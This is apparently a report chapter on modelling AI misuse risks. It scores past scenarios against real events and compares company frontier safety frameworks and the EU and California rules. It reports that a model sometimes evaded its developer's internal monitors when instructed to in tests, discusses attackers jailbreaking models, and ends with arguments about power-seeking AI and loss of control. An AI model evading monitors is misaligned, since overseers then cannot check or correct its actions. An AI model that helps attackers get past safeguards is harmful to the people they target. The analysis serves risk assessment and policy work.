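SaferAI assumes in its models that defences stay the same while attackers improve. This assumption makes a large difference in the invented example at the start of this section, where the gangs cause $135 million of damage with AI. If companies respond by improving their backups, and the last step of the attack then succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 50, the damage falls to $81 million. If that step succeeds only about 15 per cent of the time, the increase due to AI disappears.

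The researchers left out improvements because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a few months but less so for several years. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to increase the danger from worms at first, because users take time to install patches even when developers write them quickly. They think defenders might start to benefit 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool appears, as software checked with it replaces older versions. A single annual figure could hide both the early danger and the later improvement.

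SaferAI also leaves safeguards on the AI system out of its estimate. It assumes that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, either by getting round its restrictions or by downloading a similar model. If only 40 per cent of the gangs that want a particular model's help could get it, and the rest carried on as before, the model would add much less harm. SaferAI suggests that, as safeguards improve, estimates should include the share of attackers who can get a model's help.

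Nobody has yet shown that the models predict real losses. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep successful attacks quiet, so the probability of success is hard to estimate even without AI. Murray and colleagues describe a simple test, in which a model needs revising if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but annual losses hardly change. But each scenario covers only one kind of attacker, target and method, while published statistics usually combine many. A rise in ransomware against small companies, for example, could go unnoticed if losses from another crime fell in the same year.

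### The precedent of WASH-1400

SaferAI's case for publishing such uncertain figures draws on the history of nuclear power. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident, but by 1966 experts had realised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required estimating their probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first systematic attempt to do this for severe accidents at American reactors.

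A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, although the panel supported the general method. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, reduced the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures such as the rupture of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger. There were serious doubts about its overall probabilities, but its account of where accidents would come from was useful. The industry refined the method over decades, and regulators now use it to judge whether the chance of severe core damage is acceptably low.

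The comparison with nuclear engineering is a better reason to publish a model's structure and invite criticism than to trust its first set of numbers. Nuclear engineers also had an easier task in some ways. They can test a pump repeatedly and count how often it fails, whereas attackers may change their methods to get around new safeguards. Estimates of AI misuse need similar records of attempts, including failed ones, but private companies own much of that information. SaferAI suggests that future models could use confidential incident data like those that Rodriguez and colleagues drew on at Google to find the most expensive stages of an attack.

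## How past scenarios compare with what happened

The Reactor Safety Study predicted how reactors would fail better than it predicted how often. One set of AI misuse scenarios is now old enough for a similar check. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

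*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018, divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. The report listed 19 scenarios and illustrated some with four short stories. It gave no probabilities and warned that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts. It said that no publicly documented attack using AI was known at the time, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year.

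### The 2018 scenarios in 2023 and 2026

A scenario counts as realised if someone has done substantially what it describes, outside a research setting, with AI doing the same work as in the scenario. It is partly realised if an important element is missing, such as the kind of attacker or the degree of automation. Attempts count even if they didn't achieve what the people making them wanted. "Not seen" means there is no well-known public case, though the scenario may still have happened. The ten rows cover nine of the 19 scenarios and one of the stories.

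| Scenario | February 2023 | Late 2026 | Reason for the later code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing, and impostors on video calls | Partly | Realised | Russian spies automated their phishing; a fake video call cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Not seen | Realised | Attackers have used AI agents to search for new flaws and write exploits |
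| Hacking tools that adapt to avoid detection | Not seen | Realised | The same Russian group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it |
| Copying a company's model by querying it | Not seen | Partly | Rivals train models on its answers, which copies abilities but not parameters |
| Self-aiming weapons for unskilled attackers | Partly | Partly | AI helped to aim a gun that killed an Iranian scientist in 2020, but the attacker was a state |
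| Terrorists repurposing commercial AI | Unclear | Partly | Former members of Boko Haram describe using AI, but not the robot attacks of the scenario |
| A cleaning robot that recognises a minister and explodes | Not seen | Not seen | No known case |
| Automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Realised | Realised | Chinese police acted on automated lists of suspects |
| Fake video or audio of national leaders | Realised | Realised | A 2022 video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender |
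| Personalised disinformation for swing voters | Not seen | Partly | A company built voter-targeting tools for Malaysia, but the campaign spread little |

The details of the Russian group come from Anthropic, and the account of the gun comes from a 2021 New York Times investigation. Phishing is coded as early because of a 2019 fraud in which criminals reportedly cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy firm.

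Only two of the ten scenarios were fully realised within five years, and one of those had begun before the report came out. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. It is unclear how much of the flagging relied on AI rather than simple rules. The three realised since 2023 are all digital, and most of the evidence for them involves large language models, which barely existed in 2018.

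Brundage and colleagues were often right about why AI would help attackers. They suggested that a phisher might no longer need to speak the victim's language, and the operator who used Claude to approach Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace, because automation would let attackers stay anonymous. Anthropic does report a problem with attribution, but for a different reason. A lone criminal with AI can now run an operation that looks like a state's, so investigators can no longer infer much about who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

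The list also has gaps. Its physical scenarios are all about robots, drones and weapons, and none involves a biological attack, which is now one of the main concerns of AI companies and government testers. It also leaves out sexual images of private people made without their consent, which already had many real victims by 2024. Scoring only the scenarios on a list hides omissions like these. The ten rows cover only some of the report's scenarios, chosen partly because evidence exists for them, so five out of ten is not a success rate for the whole report.

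The evidence on terrorism is the hardest to classify. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich concludes that AI is now part of its combat and daily operations. The testimony is firsthand, but interviews alone can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology. Chatbots are now cheap and easy to use, so that preference fits Juelich's findings better than it fits the exploding-robot scenario. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts cumulative rather than revolutionary effects.

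The four stories predicted events less accurately than the list, as their extra detail would suggest. In one, large companies use neural networks to find flaws in their own software, and a year or two later criminals use the same methods to build WannaLaugh, ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices. Emergency countermeasures then disable millions more and cause outages. Nothing like WannaLaugh has appeared, but defenders did get early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and rushed patching did take down an NSA network in November 2026. An analyst who dismissed the story for its improbable ending would have missed these two useful warnings.

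### GPT-2 and the flood of false text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. It warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. Many reports took this to mean the internet might soon fill with convincing false text.

To spread disinformation at scale with GPT-2, a propagandist had to obtain the model, find it more useful than paid writers, publish its output in huge quantities and get people to read and believe it. The scenario failed at the second step. When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. Its most famous sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries. The model continued whatever text it received and couldn't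 reliably follow instructions, so someone who wanted to promote a particular lie had to discard or rewrite much of its output, which was often harder than paying people to write the lie.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have given researchers time to study the model, but it probably wasn't what prevented mass misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and no mass misuse followed even after anyone could download the original.

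The warning about GPT-2 was wrong about the model and the date, but much closer to right about how easy it would become to produce text. Better models later brought a flood of machine-written text. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles by late 2024. It also found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results. These estimates depend on software that detects AI writing, which makes mistakes, and an AI-written article isn't necessarily false. If the estimates are roughly right, though, the main obstacle is now finding readers, as it was for most of the covert influence operations that used Claude.

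### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that never happened. In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. A stronger forecast, common in the press, was that a deepfake released just before a vote would decide an election.

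The early steps in scenarios about election deepfakes, making a fake and getting it to voters, have happened. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won it easily as a write-in candidate. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost by about five percentage points. The winning party had led most polls for months, and nobody has shown how many votes the recording changed, though the case became a standard example of a deepfake deciding an election.

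The scenario failed at the step between publishing a fake and changing enough votes to alter the result. Suppose a candidate leads by 51 per cent to 49 and a fake reaches a tenth of the voters. More than one in ten of those it reaches must then switch to the opponent for the candidate to lose. Many of them will already oppose the candidate, some won't believe the fake, and others will hear it exposed before they vote.

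AI added less to election misinformation in 2024 than many people expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that content similar to the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Neither source can rule out an effect in a very close local race, or measure what people shared in private messages.

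Manipulation disrupted one national election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The intelligence files mainly concerned networks of accounts and undisclosed payments to influencers, both of which are ways to reach an audience.

Deepfakes have worked much better for fraud than for swinging elections. The people who defrauded Arup had to convince one employee until the money was transferred, while swinging an election requires convincing thousands of people who hear from rival campaigns every day. A forecast based only on how realistic deepfakes had become would have missed this difference.

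### What misuse reports can show

Much of the evidence for the late-2026 codes comes from AI companies. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

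To appear in the report, an operation had to use Claude, attract Anthropic's attention, leave enough evidence to investigate and seem interesting enough to publish. Each condition changes the mix of cases. The following figures are invented:

| | Fraud | Spyware |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the world | 10,000 | 20 |
| Use this company's model | 2,000 | 10 |
| Detected by the company | 100 | 8 |
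| Published | 2 | 4 |

A reader who counted the published cases would think spyware was twice as common as fraud, when fraud is 500 times as common.

One well-documented case refutes the claim that nobody can or will misuse a model in a particular way. If a hacktivist used a model to exploit a previously unknown flaw, such attacks are possible. But estimating how often they happen requires knowing how many people tried, how many used other models and how many escaped notice. A longer report next year could result from more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

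Larger samples can have the same problem, including the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues classified. Their risk score also adds its components, whereas an estimate of expected harm would multiply them. Adding them is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the scores don't predict whether attacks will succeed.

Comparisons within one sample are more reliable, if detection didn't change too much. Guru and colleagues found that in the second half of the year they studied, development of attack tools fell by 12 per cent while searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 per cent. Better detection could explain a general rise in dangerous cases more easily than a change in attackers' methods.

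Companies could also learn more by comparing their findings. Microsoft had already described the method that the Russian group used to attack people through hotel Wi-Fi, which makes Anthropic's account more credible. Overlap can even give a rough total. If one company detects 40 operations, another detects 30, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{6} = 200$$

Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching another sample. It assumes that each company is as likely to find one operation as another. But both companies probably find the careless ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. To estimate misuse of its own service, a company could have investigators examine a random sample of accounts, though very rare misuse would require an enormous sample.

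### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Forecasters can make their predictions easier to score by stating in advance what would prove them wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard on 15 October 2026, tries to do this. A pre-mortem assumes something has gone wrong and works backwards to find out why. Here the failure is a cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack, and the suspected causes are mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

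Co-author Stephen Casper, interviewed by Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model (one that only its developer can run) with poor safeguards.

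The numerical threshold is easy to score, but the expectation about the model is harder. Almost everyone will think a closed model was poorly safeguarded if it has just helped someone kill 50 people. To avoid judging by the outcome, the scorers would have to define "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, perhaps by how long independent testers took to get past the protections. They would also need a rule for what counts as an AI-enabled attack, since an attacker might have used a chatbot only to translate a manual. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately and destroyed the computer, investigators might never identify the model.

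The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted an AI-related security incident so serious that NATO or the United Nations would hold an urgent meeting. In discussing how to score this prediction, the report notes that an ordinary debate would be weak evidence because the UN Security Council already holds scheduled debates on AI. Requiring an urgent meeting is a useful scoring rule but an imperfect one, because whether diplomats call such a meeting depends on politics as well as the severity of the incident.

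If a forecaster attached a probability *p* to each of the nine predictions, a standard measure called the Brier score could grade them:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *o* is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives a prediction a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The average covers nine predictions, but they aren't independent tests because all of them concern the same first attack. If that attack turned out to be a cyberattack by a well-funded group, several predictions might succeed or fail together.

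There may also be no attack to compare the predictions with. They describe how an attack would happen, so a decade without one would leave them untested. Casper hopes the work will help prevent an attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen again.

### Rare harms and prevented harms

Phishing gangs and the people who defend against them find out within days whether a new method works. A catastrophe that might happen once in several decades provides almost no feedback. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance of a major attack is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90 per cent at the lower rate and 60 per cent at the higher. After ten such years, the analyst should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Even that increase is too large if AI was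 too weak to help attackers in the first few years.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Lucretius problem worsens the gaps in analysts' lists of scenarios. This problem is the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, like someone who assumes that the tallest mountain they have seen is the tallest in the world. The paper proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios before anything similar has happened.

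Insurance offers a precedent for putting numbers on such scenarios. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Requiring a price doesn't make it accurate, but it does commit the insurer to an estimate of the likelihood and the loss that others can challenge.

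Successful prevention makes past scenarios even harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues wrote about attacks to expect if adequate defences didn't develop, so a scenario that never came true may have been wrong or may have prompted people to prevent it. Suppose 20 groups try to use a model for an attack in a given year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success without safeguards and a 0.5 per cent chance with them. The chance that no attack succeeds that year is 36 per cent without safeguards and 90 per cent with them. If no group intended to attack, it would be 100 per cent. Someone who knows only that no attack succeeded can hardly tell whether the safeguards worked or there was no threat, and may conclude that the safeguards were a waste of money.

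The 20 attempts distinguish the two. A company can count the attempts it blocks and ask specialists whether the withheld help would have been enough to complete the attack. Another approach is to look at people who didn't have the protection. The unofficial copy of GPT-2 made this comparison possible by accident, and servers that never received the October 2026 PHP patches could do so now. If attackers take over many of the unpatched servers and few of the patched ones, the patches probably prevented real harm, although owners who neglect patches may neglect other defences too. No such comparison group exists for an engineered epidemic, which would also reach people whose governments had taken precautions.

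## How companies and regulators use threat scenarios

Before anyone can see how people will misuse an AI model, its developer has to decide whether to release it. The leading developers have published policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, for making these decisions. A company typically starts with a threat scenario, works out which abilities a model would need to make it possible, and sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards.

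### From scenario to safeguard at OpenAI

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went through each of these stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its worst cyber scenario, a single actor uses a model to break into military or industrial systems. The scarcity of zero-days and new methods limits such attacks today.

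A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the further tests that followed.

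| Test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known Chrome flaws) | Full marks | Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training |
| A widely used browser | A working attack on the official release after 41 hours | One product |
| The core of a hardened operating system | Full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours | One product |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security firm Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for the previous model | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |

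The ExploitBench score is the weakest evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. The browser and operating system tests fit the threshold better, because the supervising experts were not allowed to suggest ideas. But they covered only two products, while the threshold refers to "many" systems, and Irregular saw no success against the best-defended targets. OpenAI still concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was the cautious choice, because leaving a dangerous model with weak safeguards could be worse than the delay a mistaken designation causes.

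At this level the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It doesn't define those safeguards, a gap that the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. OpenAI therefore had to set the standard when it already had a model that needed one. It paused only some of the work on Astra and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

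OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use its Astra model for advanced security work, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and in a jailbreak test the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Protection therefore also depends on noticing people who keep trying, and OpenAI says it monitors high-risk accounts across conversations.

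The same abilities would be dangerous in a misaligned model, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when instructed to in tests.

### Four frameworks in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, ties its decisions most closely to scenarios. It lists outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, the threat scenarios that could lead to each, and the abilities a model would need. In the scenario for large financial losses from fraud, AI finds the victims, wins their trust and moves the money, all much more cheaply than people could. The abilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and getting funds past money-laundering controls. Meta then looks for the largest bottlenecks in today's scams and tests whether the model could remove them.

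The revision should lead more models to cross the risk thresholds, but crossing one is now less likely to stop a release. Under the 2025 version, a model was high-risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, whereas now it need only "substantially contribute" to one. The prescribed response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

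Anthropic loosened its commitments more openly. The first version of its policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. OpenAI has a narrower exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

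| Company | Latest version | Misuse threats with thresholds | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale fraud | Broader thresholds, softer responses |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | A separate document on legal requirements |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Industry-wide recommendations, regular risk reports |
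| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |

All four also set thresholds for automated AI research or for losing control of a model. Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks because the company dropped that category in its February rewrite, after leaving it undecided in the previous version. It still restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking abilities, so a company can act on a scenario without setting a threshold for it. But when it does, outsiders have no earlier commitment to judge the decision against.

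### Why biological and cyber threats dominate

*Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that companies choose to focus on risks with large-scale effects, a credible path to extreme harm, and consequences that could be immediate or irreversible. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that threat modelling usually begins with the worst outcomes, which analysts find partly by studying past disasters such as NotPetya. Starting from disasters works well for finding sudden harm but tends to leave out harm that builds up slowly.

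OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "New" means that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without advanced AI. Meta's criteria are nearly the same. Both companies have sensibly not set thresholds for nuclear weapons, because the materials are very hard to get and would still be a bottleneck for an attacker.

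OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks in April 2025. It said that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society, and that the risk did not meet its criteria, which require severe harm. It still bans political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations. The persuasion experiments give this decision some support, since most of the effect on opinions wore off within months. They also show that persuasion is easy to measure, so difficulty measuring it would be a poor reason to leave it out.

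Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind said the change built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold also requires harm on a severe scale, so a chatbot that sells expensive loans might never reach it. Having the threshold gives Google DeepMind a level to test for before release.

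The strongest criticism of these choices is that the reasons given for them are incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Meta gave criteria for including a risk but did not explain why the excluded ones failed them. None of the twelve companies studied had a real process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

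None of the four frameworks in the table has a threshold for surveillance. Surveillance would meet some of the criteria, since it has a clear path to harm and reading a million people's messages every day would be unaffordable without AI. But the harm is gradual, and deaths and financial losses are poor measures of the effect on people who stop criticising their government. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes. Companies can also ban surveillance in their terms of use, as Anthropic does, but such rules mostly take effect after release, whereas a threshold can delay the release.

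### What the law requires in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For each systemic risk they identify, the code's safety chapter requires signatories to develop risk scenarios, build a risk model from them using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be qualitative.

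Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so in Europe it must assess harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the risk it removed from its own list. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and must show its compliance another way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not require threat scenarios. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. These kinds include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear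 weapon, and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang closely directs the model might therefore not count.

The choice of definition matters because the damage thresholds can differ a hundredfold. NotPetya's $10 billion of damage would be ten times California's $1 billion threshold if all of it counted as property damage, but well below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither definition would cover surveillance that injured nobody. California's definition would probably also exclude a fraud that took $1,000 from each of a million people in separate incidents, although Meta's framework might cover it.

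OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit both sets of rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep their promises vague.

### Scoring the frameworks

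Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

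The questions about risk modelling included whether a company maps the steps from a model to a harm, prioritises the most likely and severe risks, and has outsiders check the work. Meta scored highest, with 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31 per cent. They were the only companies to publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. xAI set out five steps by which AI might help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity for any of its risk models.

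The companies also said little about how well their safeguards against misuse had to work, and none scored above 10 per cent for setting a numerical standard. Meta's 2026 revision gives one as an example. In a test about biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical adversarial attacks. This is specific enough to criticise, since on this test alone Meta could accept a model that gave unsafe answers to more than half of the adversarial prompts.

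SaferAI's scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. A company might also have good internal scenarios and publish nothing about them. AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas SaferAI gave the two almost equal scores. SaferAI based its criteria on a framework its own staff had helped develop, and it had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy. It published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

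### A common threshold based on expected harm

Even clear thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold, the level below "Critical", but not Google DeepMind's. They argue that such differences pressure careful companies to match the weakest standard.

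They propose a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. For misuse, the minimum would be based on the expected harm that a model adds in a year, calculated much as SaferAI does. The estimate would then be adjusted for who can use the model:

$$E(\text{added harm under release } r) = s_r \times E(\text{added harm with public access})$$

Here *s<sub>r</sub>* is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. It is lower if only approved customers can, and it may be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose a model would add $10 billion of harm a year with public access, and the common limit is $5 billion. If *s<sub>r</sub>* is 0.1 for approved customers, releasing the model only to them would add $1 billion and stay within the limit. If *s<sub>r</sub>* is 2 for an open-weight release, releasing the model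 that way would add $20 billion.

Anterola and colleagues chose most of these values themselves, as illustrations, and the evidence for *s<sub>r</sub>* is especially weak. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year by one estimate, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a model raised the total by 2 per cent, it would add $10 billion using the first figure and $332 million using the second, so it would exceed a limit of $1 billion a year only with the first.

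For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a numerical minimum. For automated AI research, they proposed a threshold based on how fast AI is improving, because that risk has no single path to harm. The method is therefore closest to working for cyberattacks, where there are many past losses to count. The method would leave room for judgement, but companies would have to state their assumptions in a form that an auditor could dispute. Without a body that can inspect the evidence and impose penalties, a company could still choose whichever assumptions suited its release plans.

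### Publishing scenarios safely

A detailed scenario helps critics see where an argument might be wrong, but it may also help an attacker decide which step to work on. The bottleneck is often the most useful part for both. A specialist can check the claim that attackers fail because they cannot do X, which a model could teach them, but an attacker could also use that claim as advice.

Companies usually publish a scenario's actor, outcome and general ability but withhold the detailed steps. Meta leaves out the full list of steps and abilities in each scenario. One of its published biological scenarios describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill who become able to carry out complex laboratory work. The description gives no target or sequence of steps, so outsiders can't tell which step Meta thinks is hardest. OpenAI withheld the details of Astra's exploits and didn't name the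 browser or operating system that Astra broke into.

How long the details need to stay secret depends on the threat. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the patch, and a company can often publish its evidence at that point, but a method for making a biological virus may stay dangerous for decades.

A company can publish some of its reasoning from the start. It could give the probability it assigns to each broad step, such as "obtain the material" or "avoid detection", without explaining how anyone would do it. It could also state which test result would change its estimate. Readers could then check whether the overall probability follows from the steps and whether the company revised its estimate when a new model produced that result.

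Testing a model on a harmless substitute for a real threat can also help. In one of its biological tests, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. The company can describe such a test in some detail because the viruses don't infect people. But someone has to show that a model's skill with the substitute predicts its skill with the real threat.

For the rest, someone outside the company has to see the full version. OpenAI gave Irregular and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, access to Astra before its release, and published some findings that complicated its own, such as Irregular's on hardened targets. Anthropic plans outside reviews of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can now request a review and approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). European signatories have to give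 their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can read material withheld from the public.

SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published version after an incident. To find errors earlier, a company could plant a few false probabilities in the confidential version, as Murray and colleagues did with their expert, and see whether the reviewers object.

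## How scenarios differ from broad arguments about existential risk

Some of the companies' thresholds concern dangers that don't require a malicious user, such as losing control of a model. The usual case for worrying about loss of control is a broad existential-risk argument. It starts from general premises about advanced AI, rather than from an attacker and a victim, and doesn't rely on one particular path to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

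### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed versions of the broad argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand the world well enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

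Carlsmith gave each of the six premises in his argument a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Superforecasters later reviewed the argument, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their figures.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
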